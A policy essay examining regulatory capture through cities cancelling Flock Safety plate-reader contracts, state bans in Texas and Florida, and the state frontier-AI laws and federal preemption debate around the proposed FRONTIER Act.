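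Other causes also contributed, because cancellations rose fourfold in a single month, too fast for each council to have evaluated its own cameras. News of abuse by individual officers spread nationally, as did the case of a Texas sheriff's office that searched for a woman who had had an abortion. A sheriff's officer wrote that the search was for her safety, CAI (2026) reported. Campaigners made it easier for residents to act on this news. The DeFlock The USA site that carries *Why Some Cities Are Pulling the Plug on ALPRs* (2026) also offers action guides, a directory of local chapters, a library of documents and its own list of cancellations. In New Bedford, a speaker from the ACLU of Massachusetts told residents about a surveillance ordinance the group had already drafted. These groups had little interest in publicising the cases the cameras helped to solve.

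Federal immigration policy also changed. A council that joined a national network in 2023 could not have known how many searches immigration officers would want to make two years later. In San Diego, Whitburn changed his mind partly because of the policy change, which does not mean his earlier votes were mistaken given what he knew at the time.

Councils learned a good deal about who was searching the data and almost nothing new about crime. As testing grounds, the towns revealed only the product's risks, and they did so late. Flock had thousands of customers before most of them checked their search records, and the towns that cancelled had already contributed months or years of data on their drivers' movements. Flock's agreement with Los Angeles for the cameras lent after the fire let the company keep the data for five years.

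The cancellations led Flock to make concessions that also benefit the towns that kept their cameras. The company said it would cut its default data storage period from 30 days to seven, and it changed its terms to forbid customers from using the system to stalk or harass people. Canceling contracts put more pressure on vendors than the GovAI Coalition's polite questions about performance, which they had largely ignored.

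The reversals also help show whether Flock had captured these governments. Councils in San Diego and New Bedford changed course once they knew more, which is unusually good evidence that informed residents would not have chosen the earlier policies. Flock's responsibility is less clear, since New Bedford's police wrote the vague budget line and San Diego's police misused the system. The case against Flock is strongest in Oxnard, where, by the city's account, the company's software overrode a choice the police had made about their own data.

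### Texas, Florida and the state capitals

Flock also spent $102,000 in 2025 lobbying for state legislation that would expand its network, according to News From The States' *Flock Safety spent $102,000 lobbying last year. Today cities are demanding safeguards* (2026). That is a small sum for a company worth billions of dollars, and about what New Bedford would pay for 56 cameras for a year. The Los Angeles Police Foundation gave six times as much for plate readers in one city over about six months. Flock's spending alone doesn't show that its lobbying changed any state law.

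Texas is a more serious example of hidden spending than any of these cities, and it shows that a larger government can hide a much larger purchase. According to The Record, The Texas Tribune reported in late August 2026 that a state agency had secretly taken $30 million from a tax on car insurance to pay for a large network of Flock cameras. That is more than 800 times New Bedford's yearly bill, and at New Bedford's price it would pay for more than 16,000 cameras for a year.

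On August 28, just before the story appeared, Governor Greg Abbott barred state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras. His press secretary cited a Lufkin police officer who faced 100 felony charges for misusing Flock's data. Three days later, Florida's transportation department barred all brands of plate reader from state highways. Governor Ron DeSantis had complained that where people drive is "none of the government's damn business". Both governors are Republicans, while many of the cities that had cancelled earlier were worried about a Republican president's immigration policy.

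Neither order required local police to give up Flock on local roads, but many did. El Paso and several smaller Texas cities and counties ended their contracts after Abbott's announcement. In Florida, several sheriffs dropped Flock after DeSantis's remarks, and many of them stopped using its cameras everywhere, not just on the highways where the state had banned them.

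## State AI laws and the fight over federal preemption

Laws on police technology mostly regulate what a government's own officers may use. Since 2024, several states have also regulated the companies that develop AI, which sell the same models nationwide. Many of these companies want Congress to replace the state laws with a single national one. Defenders of state laws can cite this as evidence against capture, since companies that could easily steer state legislatures would presumably be happy to leave the rules to the states.

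### Three laws from one template

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047. The new law covers developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations to train. Only a handful of models meet that threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts expect more than 200 by 2030. The heaviest duties apply to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state.

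New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* explains that Governor Kathy Hochul approved it that December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. The legislature then replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines to a tenth, or $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer that barely meets the revenue test, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from 2 percent of annual revenue to 0.2 percent.

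New York kept some rules of its own. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and that a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules.

Illinois's governor signed the third law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, as in New York, but only 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). California already had a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent danger of death.

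Illinois's main addition is a yearly independent audit, the first such requirement in the country, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes. Audits had been proposed before, in an earlier version of New York's bill that Lichfield (2025) describes in *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois also barred its cities and counties from regulating AI.

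| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Heaviest duties apply to | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if death is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
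| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |

The template spread fast, but the states had few results to learn from. Hochul asked for California's wording before California's law had taken effect. When Illinois acted, SB 53 was six months old and the RAISE Act had not taken effect, so nobody could know whether either law made models safer. Hochul probably copied California to give developers one set of definitions to follow instead of two. She had said in September 2025 that "it's hard when one state has a set of rules" and others have their own. Apart from the deadlines and the audit, the three states are testing much the same rules.

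### Colorado's law that never took effect

Colorado went further than any of these states and then retreated. Its AI Act, passed in May 2024, covered software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. The act would have required developers, and the employers, lenders and others who used their products, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it but asked the legislature to revisit it before it took effect in February 2026. Legislators could not agree on changes in 2025 and only postponed the act until June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

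Polis set up a working group that autumn to find a compromise. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, then sued to overturn the act, and the U.S. Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. A federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026, and legislators introduced a replacement four days later, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*. The Senate passed the replacement 34 to 1 and the House passed it 57 to 6, ComplianceHub.Wiki reports, and Polis signed it on May 14.

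The new law takes effect in January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. Companies must still give people information and certain rights when software materially influences an important decision about them. But the new law drops the duty of care and the required impact assessments and risk-management programmes. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* says the law makes developers liable only for uses they intended, marketed or agreed to in a contract. The privacy group EPIC complained that the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

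Industry pressure on Colorado is unusually easy to trace. xAI's lawsuit is public, and Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid doing business in the state. *The Future of AI Is in the States* (Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023) describes the leverage behind such warnings. Differing state rules cost firms money, but firms can also win concessions from states that compete for their business.

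The effect of this pressure is harder to judge. Polis had doubts when he signed the original act, and he later asked Congress to override state AI laws like his own. His working group started months before the court order, so the lawsuit may have sped up a rewrite that was coming anyway. xAI also had the federal government's help, so this is a poor example of a company capturing a state by itself.

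Colorado is still a plausible case of what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which firms use their influence to loosen a rule. Showing this would require evidence that the original act would have served residents better than the looser version. There is no evidence either way, because the act never took effect and nobody could measure how much discrimination it would have prevented or how many employers it would have driven out.

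### From a moratorium to a national floor

In May 2025 the U.S. House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws as part of a budget bill, with no federal rules to replace them. David Rubenstein, a law professor, argued in Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* that the ban was probably unconstitutional, because Congress can override state laws by regulating companies itself but cannot order states not to legislate. Seventeen Republican governors wrote a letter against the ban. A five-year compromise failed in the Senate, which voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to strike the ban from the bill, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*.

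President Trump then tried to achieve much the same without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

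In July the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement asserting that existing federal rules already override state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

The administration also pressured states directly. In Utah, a frontier AI bill by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter about it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia later ousted a sitting senator and will join that chamber.

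Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have tried to write a federal law to replace the state laws. Their first draft, in June 2026, would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would override less state law and require more of developers.

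The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the July version. Large developers would publish safety plans and undergo yearly audits, much as in Illinois. The very largest would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier with access to their internal records at any time. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the publication, audit or verification rules, and up to ten times that for defying a suspension. In return, states could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. The summary names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets.

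On November 19 Trahan proposed changing that clause to "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. The bill was still in committee at the end of November. If Congress does not pass the bill before the term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats control.

### Why developers prefer Congress

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have both campaigned for preemption. The investment firm's *Who Regulates AI* warns that one big state "could set the rules for the nation". Outsiders can't calculate what such groups have spent on preemption, because federal lobbying reports don't divide a firm's spending by issue.

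Rubenstein thinks American federalism is "more resilient to regulatory capture" because a policy that fails in one legislature can always be tried in another. The industry's preference for Congress doesn't necessarily support his view, because firms could prefer Congress even if each individual state were easier to influence.

Suppose a developer defeats 80 percent of the strict bills it fights in state legislatures, but only half of those it fights in Congress. If one strict state law is enough to make it change its model for the whole country, and ten states take up such bills, the developer has to win all ten fights to avoid the change. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of that is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent, compared with 50 percent in Congress. The developer would have to win about 93 percent of its state fights before it preferred to leave the matter to the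 states.

Real legislatures watch each other, which changes the odds. If the other nine always copied the first, the developer would again have an 80 percent chance and would favour the states. New York and Illinois did follow California to some extent, so the real chance is probably somewhere in between. National influence may also be cheaper to buy, as in Bardhan and Mookherjee's model.

So the industry's preference is evidence about the fifty states taken together, but very weak evidence about any one of them. A vendor of police cameras is in the opposite position, because when it loses a town it loses one contract and keeps the rest of its business. Rubenstein's argument therefore holds for rules on AI developers but not for police purchases.

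### The cost of many laws, or dislike of the rules

Developers instead say they want one national law because obeying many state laws is expensive. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions about how much faster adoption would be.

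Differing state laws do impose costs, but these are probably modest for the companies that the frontier laws cover. AI Frontiers knew of no case where obeying one state AI law meant breaking another. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, add that carmakers and toy makers cope with local rules, and that AI companies already comply with stricter ones in Europe. Startups are more vulnerable, since the legal fees for just updating a privacy policy can use up about a tenth of a month's budget. But few startups have $500 million in revenue, so their legal costs are a better argument against a law like Colorado's than against SB 53.

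Two episodes from before AI, both described in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), show how to tell whether an industry objects to the cost of complying with many laws or to a particular rule. In one, California set the first American limits on car emissions in the early 1960s, and carmakers argued that the state was a special case that others didn't need to follow. They asked for national standards only after New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering limits too. The industry could accept two standards but not more, which is what one would expect if its main worry was the number of different rules.

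In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. No other state had a similar law in force when it took effect, and less than a month later President Obama signed an act that replaced it with a far weaker national standard. Food companies feared that other states would follow Vermont, but they had only one such state law to comply with, so their objection must have been to the rule itself rather than to the difficulty of complying with many.

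The AI evidence is mixed. Support for the 2025 moratorium does not help separate the two explanations, because the moratorium would have removed both the differences between state laws and the duties in them. SB 1047 is more informative. According to Rubenstein, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all fought that bill when California was the only state close to passing such a law, although they had told Congress that they supported government oversight. Their opposition looks more like the Vermont case than the early years of car emissions rules.

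The FRONTIER Act could better test whether companies want uniform rules or object to the duties themselves. A company that mainly wants uniformity should have welcomed the July version, despite its heavy fines, and should oppose the November one, which would let stricter state laws stand. A company that dislikes the duties should oppose both. Trahan's office quoted nine organisations that praised the July bill. CCIA was not among them, but that doesn't mean it opposed the bill. Firms' responses to the full text of the November version may provide clearer evidence.

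The laws states have enacted are more direct evidence on capture than any of this, and they show that AI companies have influence in state capitals but sometimes lose. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it. Illinois added audits to a template that had none. However, New York cut its fines by 90%, and Colorado dropped its duty of care.

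### An experiment without a control group

A state rule for a model sold nationwide is a poor experiment, even if an independent legislature wrote it. Suppose California's SB 53 led developers to make their models safer, and harmful incidents fell from 10 to 7 per million users. Developers can't easily train a separate model for each state, as Kevin Frazier pointed out in The Regulatory Review, so Texans would get the same safer model and incidents there would also fall to 7 per million. A researcher who compared the two states would find no difference and might conclude that the law had done nothing.

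Comparing the whole country before and after a state AI law does not isolate the law's effect, because developers release new models every few months, with different abilities and safeguards, and any of those changes could explain a rise or fall. The catastrophes these laws are meant to prevent are also so rare that there may be none to count. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, compares state AI laws to a laboratory accident, saying "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment" (Nicastro, 2025, *Strangling AI, One State at a Time*).

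States can still learn whether such a law is workable. By the end of 2028, Illinois should know how much an audit costs and whether developers follow the safety plans they publish. California could use those findings right away, because the auditors will have examined the same companies. Flock's customers could use one another's audits in much the same way. But an audit can't show how many incidents the law prevented.

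Of the state laws, Colorado's original act was the best suited to a proper comparison, but the legislature repealed it before it took effect. Its duties fell partly on employers and lenders, so an employer in Denver could have followed them while one in Salt Lake City did not. Researchers could then have compared who got hired in the two cities.

### Building AI and using it

Several writers on both sides of the preemption debate distinguish rules for building AI from rules for using it. Lichfield compares the first to telling Ford what cars it may make and the second to setting a speed limit. He would accept a narrow moratorium on rules for developers but let states regulate uses as they please and watch what happens.

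Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the most forceful case for a national rule on development. He told a House committee that the idea of states as laboratories fails when one or two large states in effect impose their standard on everyone, and that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence that federal officials have (Thierer 2025, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). He is right about the reach of these laws, since they apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use. A company that operates in all three states will probably build its procedures around New York's deadline and Illinois's audit. But so far these rules mostly require disclosure, which imposes less on other states' residents than a rule about what a model may do.

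Sanders and Schneier reply that states can act quickly and fit their rules to local needs. Speed is a good argument for state laws on developers while Congress does nothing. The argument from local needs supports rules about how AI is used better than it supports laws on developers, because hospitals and police forces vary from place to place much more than models do.

Frazier doubts that states learn much from their laws. In *The Case for Private AI Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review, he argues that states seldom check whether a rule worked, and that useless laws survive through inertia and capture. He thinks companies are better places to test policies, because even a small startup may have more users than Wyoming has residents, and it can measure a policy's effect and change it quickly. He admits that this depends on strong competition and that companies may keep their results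 to themselves. As a remedy, he proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which a state relaxes some rules for a company in exchange for data.

Frazier's complaint about states has some support. Lawfare calls SB 53 an outlier because it requires regular reviews of its own definitions. Virginia's facial recognition law had an expiry date and a reporting rule but still produced no figures. But secrecy is a bigger problem for private experiments than Frazier allows. For example, the public did not see Milpitas's unfavourable evaluation of PredPol for seven years. A company also has more reason to study its customers than to study other people its product affects, such as applicants rejected by a hiring tool. Voluntary standards work only when governments can credibly threaten to regulate, according to The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

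Congress has seldom had to choose between leaving a technology to the states and taking it over completely. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that it usually replaces state laws with a federal rule and rarely preempts a whole field. After a wave of state bills on food labels, it wrote tough national rules that states could enforce but not change. The FRONTIER Act would similarly let state attorneys general help enforce it. In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins thought that conflicting state laws were still more a risk than an existing problem, and that Congress should begin with model development. The three frontier laws have since made state rules more alike, which weakens the case for acting quickly but also gives Congress a text that several states have already accepted.

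None of the main proposals for a national law since the moratorium would take control of police technology away from the states. Thierer lists law enforcement among the subjects where local knowledge matters. According to the National Law Review, the White House framework would leave states in charge of their own use of AI, including in policing. The FRONTIER Act preserves state rules on procurement and use. San Diego could still switch off its cameras under either proposal. A city is more likely to lose such powers to its own state. Louisiana, for example, overrode New Orleans's limits on immigration enforcement. Illinois's ban on local AI rules might limit Chicago in the same way, if courts read it to cover a city's rules for its own police.
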